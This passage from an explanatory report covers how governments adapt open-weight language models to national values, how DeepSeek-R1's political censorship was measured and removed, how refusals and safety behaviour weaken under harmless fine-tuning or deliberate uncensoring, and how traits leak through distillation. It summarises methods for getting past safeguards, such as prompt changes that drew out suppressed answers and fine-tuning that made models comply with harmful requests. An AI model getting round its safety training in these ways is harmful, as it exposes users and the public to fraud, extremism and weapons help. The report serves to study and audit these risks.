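4. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two options.

Dang and colleagues placed the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses the survey to position countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and draws on questions about God, obedience, abortion, national pride and authority. The other runs from "survival" to "self-expression" and draws on questions about security, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust in other people. The targets were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. On average, combining steering with a detailed description of the country brought each model closer to the targets than either method alone.

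Steering was imprecise, though. When Dang and colleagues moved a model one unit along the intended axis, it also moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. A ministry that wanted more respect for religion could therefore get a model that is also less accepting of gay people or less willing to support a petition. Some of this side effect is realistic, because the two axes are correlated among real countries (*r* = 0.47). But a country can be both devout and trusting, and that combination would be hard to reach with a single steering direction. Adding the country description cut the side effect to 0.53 for Meta's Llama but made little difference for the other two models.

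Steering also lowered the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the most damaging setting, Google's Gemma dropped from 60.8 to 53.0 percent, while Qwen lost 3 points and Llama about 2. Beyond a certain point, stronger steering didn't shift the models any further. These models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might separate the two axes better.

### Fine-tuning on surveys and stories

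Fine-tuning, unlike prompting or steering, stores the adaptation in the weights. Most studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Training an adapter takes little compute. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained each of theirs in under 15 minutes on one chip.

The obvious training data is the survey itself. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures on World Values Survey answers, then tested each one on identifying offensive posts from all ten. If this training had taught the adapters about their cultures, each should have done best on posts from its own culture.

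Home advantage was measured by dividing each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score that any adapter achieved there. If the Korean adapter scored 30 on Korean posts and the Turkish one had the best score, 40, Korea would contribute 0.75. An average of 1 means that every adapter achieved the best score on its own culture. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.76, with no clear home advantage.

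Survey training also made the chat version of Llama slightly worse at spotting offensive posts. Its average score on that task fell from 30.0 to 28.0, and its general knowledge score fell from 45.4 to 42.8. However, it answered in the required format more often, and the share of invalid replies fell from 21 to 11 percent. A model can therefore gain points on a cultural benchmark just by learning the answer format.

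Adilazuarda and colleagues then added NormAd, a collection of stories about everyday situations and the social rules that apply to them. Llama's home advantage score rose to 0.89 and its score on offensive posts to 40.9. The stories probably helped because they show how people act on values that the survey only records, such as what people who respect elders do when one enters the room. However, Gemma and Qwen hardly improved at spotting offensive posts. Training on the stories without the survey cut Llama's knowledge score to 19.6 and Gemma's to 8.1. Adding Wikipedia articles to the survey and the stories lowered the home advantage score for all three models. Survey answers combined with stories look like the best training data to start with, but the evidence comes from one kind of task and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

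Fine-tuning can also move errors from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three open-weight models on the question about God, asking each to answer as members of 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education. They then took the five groups that the Polish model Bielik represented worst, all American, and trained it on those groups' answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion.

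Bielik's error on the question about God, which was not part of its training, fell by 16.8 percent for the five groups. The training seems to have moved the model's answers up the scale for almost everyone, rather than teaching it what each group believes. This reduced the error for Americans, who are fairly religious, and for 20 of the 23 groups from Slovakia, where people give similar answers. In China, where 52 percent of people choose the lowest answer, the error rose for 20 of 23 groups, by 50 percent on average. The five groups with the largest errors were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards, most of them over 65.

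The average error across the 58 groups outside the training set rose by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant, so a single overall score would not have shown the damage. The same damage could occur between the regions or generations of one country, which may matter more to an American ministry than how its chatbot represents elderly Chinese people. The training method also taught Bielik only the most common answer in each group, which encourages the fault in the 90–10–0 example.

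The same method failed with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained it on the answers of five Chinese groups, and its average error for those groups rose by 13.9 percent. The model is small, and it was less accurate to begin with, as it kept rating God as important even when answering as a Chinese person. The test used only one survey question, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for other topics.

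### A national value set for Sri Lanka

A country can write its own survey if the international one is too general. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 Sri Lankans in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed. They used GPT-5-Mini to turn Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of the value involved, and machine-translated these into Sinhala. For the test, they wrote 1,000 questions that each present two statements and ask whether one, both or neither is justifiable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

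| Model and method | English | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights | 72.9 → 92.5 | 49.1 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, adapter | 72.9 → 73.9 | 49.1 → 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, adapter | 72.6 → 73.6 | 56.3 → 73.5 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, adapter | 81.3 → 73.0 | 65.5 → 40.8 |

The Qwen models improved greatly in Sinhala, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement has to do with values. Muthugala and colleagues mixed 50,000 general Sinhala examples into the training data, so the models also got practice in the language. The smaller Qwen model gave invalid answers 18 percent of the time before training and almost never afterwards. Aya got worse with the same training method, possibly because it had learned to write explanations, while the test required it to choose a label.

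A more serious problem is that Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3 percent without any of this training. Many of the 40 values, such as determination, health and generosity, have supporters everywhere, as do most articles of the Swiss AI Charter. A test on which a foreign model scores this high can detect poor Sinhala or poor judgement, but it measures little of what distinguishes Sri Lankans from other people. The project also left Tamil out of both the training data and the test, although it had surveyed people in Tamil. A government that used the model as it stands would have no evidence of how the model responds to Tamil speakers in their own language.

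Near-perfect results deserve particular suspicion. In *MVPBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised Llama 2's score from 44 to more than 99 percent on a benchmark of "human values" with users from 75 countries. But GPT-4o wrote the questions and the reference answers, and the values are preferences about answers, such as fluency, creativity and factuality. DeepSeek-V3 scored 100 percent for Indonesia and 0 percent for Brazil on the same benchmark, a difference that culture is unlikely to explain.

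### Why survey scores can mislead

A model's survey score depends on how the questions are worded. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) asked older models from OpenAI and Google to imagine surveying random people about various topics, and varied the phrasing. The correlations between a model's answers to different phrasings were well below the 0.66 to 0.84 obtained by repeatedly resampling real survey respondents. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human respondents all answered the same wording. Even so, a model's consistency predicted its match with public opinion better than its language ability did. A ministry that sees a model's score rise after training should check whether the model has moved closer to the public or has only become more consistent.

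The form of the question matters too. When Dang and colleagues asked survey questions directly, Llama refused 10 percent of them with a short country prompt and 30 percent with a detailed one. Of Qwen's answers, 40 percent were a 5 or 6 out of 10, which a researcher could mistake for moderate opinions.

Models might avoid this problem when they face concrete dilemmas, but people's survey answers do not always predict their choices in such dilemmas. Dang and colleagues gave 65 people in Vietnam both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. The survey answers significantly predicted the choices for only six of the ten values, though a larger sample might have found weaker links for the other four. This fits what Yao and colleagues found in East Asia. It means a model could match a country's survey answers perfectly and still give advice that few people there would endorse.

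Improving a model's command of a language does not reliably improve its cultural fit either. Rystrøm and colleagues compared successive models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. As Google's Gemma models improved in a language, they also moved closer to the opinions of its speakers. OpenAI's models showed this pattern clearly only in English, and in Dutch they moved further away. Five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion even when answering in Dutch. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the details may have changed, but Wedgwood and colleagues' 2026 results for local-language questions support the same conclusion.

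The content of training examples may matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment in which a model trained on Japanese moral norms in English did better than one trained on Western norms in Japanese. A ministry that translates foreign examples is therefore likely to get a model that answers in the local language but still reflects the foreign outlook, much as Taiwan's CKIP model did.

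Different tests can also lead to opposite conclusions. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that none of their three models represented its home public best, and that the Chinese model represented the Chinese public worst. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) asked four models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website, and found that American and Chinese models did follow the patterns of their home countries. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

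Neither result is conclusive. Czolgowski and Iyasele used one question about religion. Negru and colleagues compared the two groups of models only on statements that divided them, which exaggerates the contrast, and the same four models had helped decide what each statement revealed about culture. A ministry would do better to test its own model on the subjects it cares about than to rely on either pattern.

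### Ukrainian and Russian versions of one model

Political claims are a harder test than survey questions because hostile governments spread their own versions of events. The language of the question can affect these answers too. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Across 67,200 ratings, the same models assessed the war differently depending on the language.

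*Friend or Foe?* (2026) tests the assumption that a model adapted for Ukrainians will resist Russian propaganda and one adapted for Russians will repeat it. It compares four open-weight models that share a base from Google's Gemma family but were trained further for different language communities. They include Lapa and MamayLM, made for Ukrainian speakers, and Saiga, made for Russian speakers. The audit covers ten contested narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English, including Russia's claim to be "denazifying" Ukraine, the idea that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, and the denial of atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol.

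Contrary to the assumption, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Because the models have the same base, the difference must come mainly from what developers did after the original pretraining. A team building a Ukrainian model may train it mostly on Ukrainian text and pay little attention to how it answers in Russian, while the developer of a Russian model has to work on its Russian answers and may use examples that do not follow the Kremlin's line. The audit does not establish whether this explanation is right, and four models are too few to show that such reversals are common.

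These results are enough to show that adapting a model to a people's language does not guarantee that its answers will reflect their political outlook. This matters in Ukraine, where many citizens speak Russian and could use a government chatbot in either language. The ten narratives also mix factual claims with claims about identity. An answer denying that Russian forces killed civilians at Bucha is wrong. For the claim that Ukrainians and Russians are "one people", the ministry has to decide whether its model should state a position or explain the dispute.

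### Acceptance checklist

Before putting an adapted model into service, the ministry should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Did it write down the target standard, the tests and the pass marks before training began?
2. Did it keep some questions, and at least one whole topic, out of the training data?
3. Does the model beat the unadapted version, random answers and a model that always gives the majority view?
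4. Does the improvement hold for each major region, generation, religion and language group, as well as on average?
5. Is the improvement larger than the variation between different wordings, answer orders and repeated runs?
6. Did it count refusals and invalid answers separately, so that better formatting cannot pass for better values?
7. Have people from the country, including minorities, judged the model's answers to realistic requests for advice, letters and complaints?
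8. Does the model get facts and contested political claims right in every language citizens use, including the language of a hostile neighbour?
9. Has it repeated the original audit and a general knowledge test, and are any losses within the limit it set?
10. Did it run all of these tests on the exact version that it will deploy or publish?

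## What third-party changes keep, remove and break

A ministry's tests cover only the version it publishes. Once other people have the weights, they can run the model as it is, train it further, or use its answers to train a different model. A national restriction may survive or disappear in the process, and other behaviour may change unintentionally. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese models, because many people outside China want to use them without their political restrictions.

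### DeepSeek-R1 on other people's machines

Two Chinese models show the difference between a restriction in the weights and one in the host's software. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 censors political questions even when run privately. When they ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B locally, it clearly refused only 13 of the same 10,030 questions, but it was much stricter on its official website.

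Naseh and colleagues built their question set around sensitive topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on those topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. To exclude ordinary safety refusals, they discarded questions that any of three American models treated as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored.

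R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped the reasoning on these questions. It gave a stock answer favourable to China 97.3 percent of the time. Its answer to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, was that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. The other 2.7 percent were outright refusals, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed almost all of the censorship.

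The set contains only questions that R1 censored, so it cannot show how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general. Naseh and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics. Its censorship was less consistent in other languages and tasks. When the researchers translated the original questions, R1 censored 99.6 percent in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. It showed no sign of censorship when it summarised and translated articles on the same subjects, so a newspaper that uses R1 to translate Chinese reports might never notice the censorship.

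The suppressed facts were still in the weights. Naseh and colleagues got full answers to 97.86 percent of the questions by changing only the prompt. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* likewise reports that Chinese models sometimes answer correctly on topics where they often refuse or make false claims. Someone who wants to remove such a restriction therefore only has to get the model to use information it already has, without teaching it what happened in 1989.

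### Versions with the censorship removed

The American search company Perplexity did this to R1 in early 2025. According to The Decoder, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages, and gathered factual answers for further training. Perplexity's page for the resulting model, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning stayed on par with the original's. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions and found none of R1's forms of censorship.

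They also tested accuracy on 600 of the questions by comparing R1 1776's answers with the full answers they had obtained from the original R1. OpenAI's o3 judged the original more accurate 62.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 58.2 percent of the time. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy that he had only signed.

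This is weak evidence that the retraining damaged the model's knowledge, since AI judges made the comparison and Naseh and colleagues were defending their own technique against Perplexity's. But the errors are a reason to follow Lin's advice to treat fine-tuning as substantive training and to test afterwards for lost abilities and shifts in values. A frank answer can still be wrong, and in Qin's case both errors made him seem more prominent in the democracy movement than he was, so a reader who distrusts the Chinese government's account might readily believe them.

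*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes modified versions of newer Alibaba models that two companies released in October 2026. One of the companies, Interpretic AI, edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B and tested the original and modified versions in Chinese on Pan and Xu's questions, 113 of which it counted as politically sensitive. Another language model classified 98 of the original's answers to these 113 questions as censored (86.7 percent), compared with 4 of the modified version's (3.5 percent). Interpretic has not published a paper or code, and does not identify the model it used to classify the answers. It warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong, a problem Naseh and colleagues found in R1 1776.

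The other company, Hirundo, looked for political effects in a task unrelated to politics. It repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service, in which users register, log in and store private text, and changed only the sentence in the instructions that named the client. Hirundo then ran standard attacks on the finished applications.

| Measure | Result for one client | Result for another client |
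|---|---|---|
| At least one attack succeeded | US defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% |
| At least one attack succeeded, although the instructions also asked for secure code | US defence contractor: 74% | Neutral client: 59% |
| Any user could read everyone's private data | Hong Kong pro-democracy group: nearly half | Neutral client: about a third |

Hirundo then trained the model further to remove its political slant. On the company's own 500 questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent. The three gaps in the table were no longer statistically significant, but one gap between the American contractor and the neutral client remained in another comparison. On ten other programming tasks, the modified model wrote working and exploitable applications about as often as the original.

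Hirundo accepts that it cannot tell whether anyone put the gaps there on purpose. It tested one model on one task, which it chose from 11 because the gap was clearest there. But other researchers have found similar effects. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 wrote severely vulnerable code 27.2 percent of the time when its instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, almost 50 percent more often than without such a mention. The consulting firm Booz Allen also found flaws in code from Chinese models, but no evidence of deliberate insertion, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Training a model to treat some names as sensitive may well change how it handles those names in every task. If so, a company that uses a Chinese model only for programming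 cannot assume that the model's political training is irrelevant.

Developers can apparently remove a model's political restrictions without removing its ordinary safety training. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored* describes a version that answers harmless questions about Chinese politics but still refuses harmful instructions. In July 2026 the company released similar versions of two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B. As with Interpretic and Hirundo, the figures come from the company that made the changes. Anoni.net had found no independent replication of the October results by 1 November. The direction of the results is believable because R1 1776 passed an outside test, but a ministry should repeat its own audit before using one of these versions.

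### What a student learns from a censoring teacher

Distillation could spread censorship further than copying does, because the model being trained can come from a different developer and country than the original. DeepSeek itself released six smaller models that it made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues found that these models mostly did not inherit R1's censorship. Of the 10,030 questions that R1 censored, each of the six censored 15 to 30 (0.15 to 0.30 percent), most of them about the Tiananmen massacre. Some later papers nevertheless describe the six models as having inherited R1's censorship.

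The misunderstanding probably arises because *R1dacted* also concludes that distillation can transfer censorship. That conclusion comes from a separate experiment, in which Naseh and colleagues set out to transfer it:

1. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a set of 1,000 reasoning examples.
2. They added between 1 and 30 questions about Taiwan, each with R1's stock answer.
3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version of the set.
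4. They tested every copy on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

With 30 added examples, about 3 percent of the training set, the model censored 95.5 percent of the 200 questions. With ten, it censored 82 percent. When Naseh and colleagues replaced the stock answers in those ten examples with one standard refusal, the rate rose to 98.5 percent, probably because a fixed sentence is easier to learn. Scores on three tests of mathematics and science barely fell, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change.

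The censorship also spread to sensitive topics that the added examples did not mention. On questions about biology, chemistry and physics, the model more often answered without writing out its reasoning, a pattern it had learned from the censored examples. Training a model to avoid one subject may therefore change its behaviour on others. The experiment started with a Chinese model, which may have been easier to train to censor than an American one.

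In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT reported a test of the opposite case, in which the training examples are unrelated to the censored topics. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, written under the name cgorlla. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. It then put 152 matched pairs of questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash and to the GPT-OSS models before and after this training. One pair covered the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with human ones (*r* = 0.948).

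On the main political pairs, the teacher's treatment of Chinese and non-Chinese questions differed by 45 points, while every student stayed within one point of its own starting model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, for example, that DeepSeek's model, when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, claimed there was no evidence that they existed. The student replied that evidence shows China held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

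A student model can sometimes learn a trait from examples that seem unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. cgorlla's test is therefore more informative than some readers of the post thought. They objected that the result was obvious because financial calculations contain nothing about Chinese politics. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) adds that traits can persist even after researchers have scrubbed them from the training data. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found that undesirable behaviour transferred robustly from two altered teachers through harmless examples.

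Anthropic reports that subliminal learning occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do not, so CTGT's finding that censorship did not transfer between them is unsurprising. The risk of transfer is greater when a developer adapts a model and then uses the adapted version to teach a fresh copy of the original. Albergotti notes that CTGT's first study covers one pair of models and does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next. It also sells distilled models, though it says none that it ships to customers uses a Chinese model.

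The results for R1, R1 1776 and CTGT's students differ because their training sets covered different subjects. Perplexity's examples covered hundreds of censored subjects, and R1 1776's answers on those subjects changed. A student model trained on the examples about Taiwan learned R1's position on Taiwan. CTGT's examples covered finance, so its students kept their existing views of China. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples probably included very few censored answers, which would explain why its six distilled models censored so little.

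On this evidence, what a teacher model was asked to write matters more than where the model came from. A ministry that uses a Chinese model to produce worked tax calculations takes a much smaller risk than one that uses it to write history lessons. It should still test the result, because an answer can teach more than its topic suggests. Early experiments with broader training sets suggest that a student model can pick up a Chinese teacher's false denials from thousands of everyday answers, even when the two models belong to different families and the few examples about China have been removed. Adding honest answers on the sensitive subjects seems to protect a student better than deleting examples.

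None of the tests for inherited censorship rules out a milder slant. Naseh and colleagues looked for stock answers and refusals in the six distilled models, so a model that discussed Taiwan at length but favoured Beijing's arguments could have passed. CTGT's scoring compared the Chinese and non-Chinese questions directly and could detect more of this slant, but only on its 152 pairs.

### Damage from harmless fine-tuning

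A modifier can also weaken protections by accident. Suppose a ministry publishes a model that refuses to help with bomb-making or extremist recruitment. If a university then trains it on ordinary questions and answers in a regional language, the model may become more willing to help with both, even though none of the new examples concern bombs or extremism.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested this with six small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They produced 1,000 everyday questions and answers in English, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages, including Hindi, Greek, Irish and Portuguese. They fine-tuned each model separately in each language, with several repeats, which produced 357 models. They then gave each model 440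 harmful requests, in English and in the language of its fine-tuning, and measured the share it fulfilled.

The effects of fine-tuning varied greatly between models. Google's smallest model often fulfilled twice as many harmful requests afterward, in every language except Irish. Alibaba's smallest model mostly fulfilled fewer, but it also followed harmless instructions less often, so the training had possibly damaged it. Meta's 3-billion-parameter model complied more often in English whichever language it was trained in, but it complied more often in the training language in only about half of the cases.

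After training in Portuguese, Google's 4-billion-parameter model fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. After training in a language other than English, it generally fulfilled fewer harmful requests in English. A Brazilian agency that ran the usual English safety test could therefore conclude that its model had become safer, when it had become much less safe for its users. One model trained in Portuguese described membership of a neo-Nazi organisation as a route to mentorship.

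Scores on a knowledge test could stay flat or even improve while compliance with harmful requests rose, so general ability did not reliably indicate safety. Hawkins and colleagues used fairly aggressive training settings, but the drift in safety also appeared in a smaller set of runs with gentler settings. The drift may be weaker in larger models, since the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models generally changed less than the smallest ones.

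These experiments concern language, and nobody appears to have run a comparable test for training on a country's values. There is little reason to expect values training to be safer, because several other kinds of harmless data can also cause damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety behaviour. Toxicity filters cannot prevent this, because the examples contain nothing toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that harmless examples with lists or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage. Government guidance contains many lists, so a ministry that trains a model on its own leaflets has a particular reason to check whether the model's safety behaviour has weakened.

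Distillation can also have mixed side effects. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models trained on a reasoning teacher's outputs with ordinary instruction-trained models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for the others. But they were better at protecting private information. In one test where the prompt encouraged a leak, they revealed the information 49.7 percent of the time, compared with 96.5 percent for the others. A modifier who checked only privacy would think the model had improved and miss that it would more often break a rule against discriminatory output, such as China's.

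Anyone who modifies a model, including a ministry that only wants to add a language, has to repeat the safety tests in each language its users speak. Hawkins and colleagues have published their translated test questions, which makes this less work for the nine languages they cover.

### Protective limits come off too

People who welcome the removal of censorship in R1 1776 may be less pleased that open weights also let others remove limits on fraud, violence and weapons. Albergotti observes that if censorship is easy to strip away, so are other guardrails. A model file does not label which refusals are censorship and which are protection.

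Many people loosen the restrictions on open-weight models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face whose names, tags or descriptions suggested this kind of change. In tests on selected models, the originals complied with 18.8 percent of unsafe requests and the modified versions with 74.1 percent on average. The requests included election disinformation, help with crimes and ways to evade regulation. Smaller models sometimes complied as readily as much larger ones, and more than half of the repositories used a format designed for ordinary consumer hardware.

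The number of repositories overstates the number of dangerous models, because the search terms included "roleplay", which covers a lot of harmless fiction, and many repositories hold repackaged copies of the same model. The difference in compliance is harder to dismiss. The top 5 percent of providers accounted for more than 60 percent of downloads, so a hosting site that wanted to make such models harder to find could focus on a small number of accounts.

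A model that refuses a great deal is not necessarily hard to change or evade; Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models in their experiment were not the hardest to get round. This is awkward for national alignment, because a political refusal in the weights still affects people who download the model and never think of changing it, while those who most want the forbidden answers can usually get them. A protective refusal has the same weakness, but it still does some good because it stops casual misuse and few legitimate users need what it withholds.

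### Leaving material out before release

A developer that expects others to remove a model's refusals can try to keep the model from learning dangerous information by removing documents on topics such as weapons or cyberattacks from the data before training.

Filtering should work best for rare, specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular weapon, because a model cannot easily work it out from the rest of its training. Filtering should do less to prevent hacking, because a model that is good at general programming already has many of the skills needed.

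Even a partial gap in a model's knowledge is harder to undo than a refusal. Removing a refusal recovers knowledge the model already has, as with R1. To restore missing knowledge, someone has to find the material, then either prepare it and train the model on it or supply it in the prompt. Most would-be attackers don't have the material, and those who do need the model less. Other users lose little as long as the developer can separate dangerous documents from useful ones, although security staff who test their own systems may lose some help.

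This approach suits values much less well, partly because they are harder to separate from other text. A developer can remove manuals for attacking computer networks, but attitudes to religion, authority or the nation run through novels, news reports and ordinary conversation. Even plain propaganda is hard to isolate, because most of the state-media text that Waight and colleagues traced had spread beyond official sites.

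Another reason is that a value concerns how a model uses knowledge. A model needs much the same facts and arguments to argue for same-sex marriage as to argue against it, and it has to recognise satire to refuse to write a satirical poem about a king. A developer that removed every text denying the Holocaust from its training data would not get a model that upholds German law, because the model would still have enough information about the Holocaust to write a denial if a user described one. It might also be worse at recognising and refuting deniers' claims.

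Filtering training data can remove knowledge of a historical event more effectively than it can instil a value. If a developer deleted every account of June 1989, training the model to speak frankly would not restore the facts. But libraries and encyclopedias hold those accounts, so a modifier could easily supply them through further training, and a user could paste an article into the conversation. Without them, the model might invent an answer. The information that governments most want to suppress for political reasons is often widely available elsewhere, so filtering is less effective for censorship than for withholding knowledge about weapons.

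A ministry that wants its values to last therefore has to rely on training that others can undo, but it can test how easily they could do so by accident. Before release, it can fine-tune copies of its model on a few hundred harmless examples in the languages that other developers are likely to add, then repeat its tests of values and safety. If a protection disappears, the ministry can strengthen it or warn users not to depend on it. Publishing the test questions with the weights, as CTGT has done with its matched pairs, would let a later developer check the effects of its own changes. Rules that apply in only one country can go into the ministry's hosted service instead of the weights.

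## Who is responsible after release, and what law can still reach

A regulator can order a company to change its hosted chatbot, but no order can change every downloaded copy of a model, so the law has to apply to the people and organizations that handle the model. Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes a 70-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face stores the files, a university in Lyon trains the model further on French political texts, and a firm in Munich runs the university's version as a public chatbot. A customer then copies one of the chatbot's answers, a denial of the Holocaust, onto his website.

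German prosecutors can charge the customer, who published the statement himself. The developer, the repository that stores the files, the modifier and the deployer (the firm that runs the chatbot) are harder to hold responsible, because they helped make the answer possible but none of them wrote or read it.

### The EU's exemptions for open models

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a provider can be based anywhere and that uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market. A Hangzhou company that uploads its model to Hugging Face is therefore the provider, rather than Hugging Face.

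A provider normally has to:

1. keep technical documentation for the authorities;
2. give information to companies that build products on the model;
3. appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere;
4. have a policy for complying with copyright law;
5. publish a summary of the training content.

Open models can be exempt from the first three duties. The Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights and architecture already makes it fairly transparent. But publication doesn't reveal the model's training data, so the copyright policy and the summary are still required.

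To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, as does a limit on the number of users. Meta's Llama licences fail because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max may fail too, since Alibaba wants a share of the revenue from other companies that host it, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

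Models that pose a "systemic risk" are never exempt. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one, and the Commission can designate others. DeepSeek-R1 is probably below that threshold. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. R1 also has a permissive licence, so it probably qualifies for the exemption. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet the two remaining duties because R1 came out before August 2025.

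R1's stock answers about Taiwan do not change how the Act applies. A European company that builds on R1 cannot use the Act to demand documentation from DeepSeek, so it has to find the model's restrictions through its own tests.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights and to society, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists large-scale manipulation as one such risk. A powerful model that systematically misled voters might meet the definition, but one that only described politicians from a Chinese or American point of view almost certainly would not.

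Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's German-language report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

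A recall would work well against a hosted model, but not against copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. If the developer has no office in Europe and is exempt from appointing a representative, the Commission might struggle even to collect a fine.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify how much someone has to change a model to become its provider. The European Commission suggests that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The rule of thumb used earlier, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives a rough estimate of that computation.

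If the Hangzhou company trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The table compares three modifications with the threshold.

| Modification | Operations used | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 50,000 times too small |
| Training Qwen3-32B on 100 billion tokens to make SEA-LION | 1.9 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 120 times too small |
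| Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | At the threshold |

A hundred million tokens is enough for 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to remove R1's censorship, and Naseh and colleagues taught a smaller model to censor questions about Taiwan with 30 examples. The university in Lyon could therefore reverse the model's stated position on almost any political subject while staying far below the threshold. Even Singapore's state-funded adaptation is far below it.

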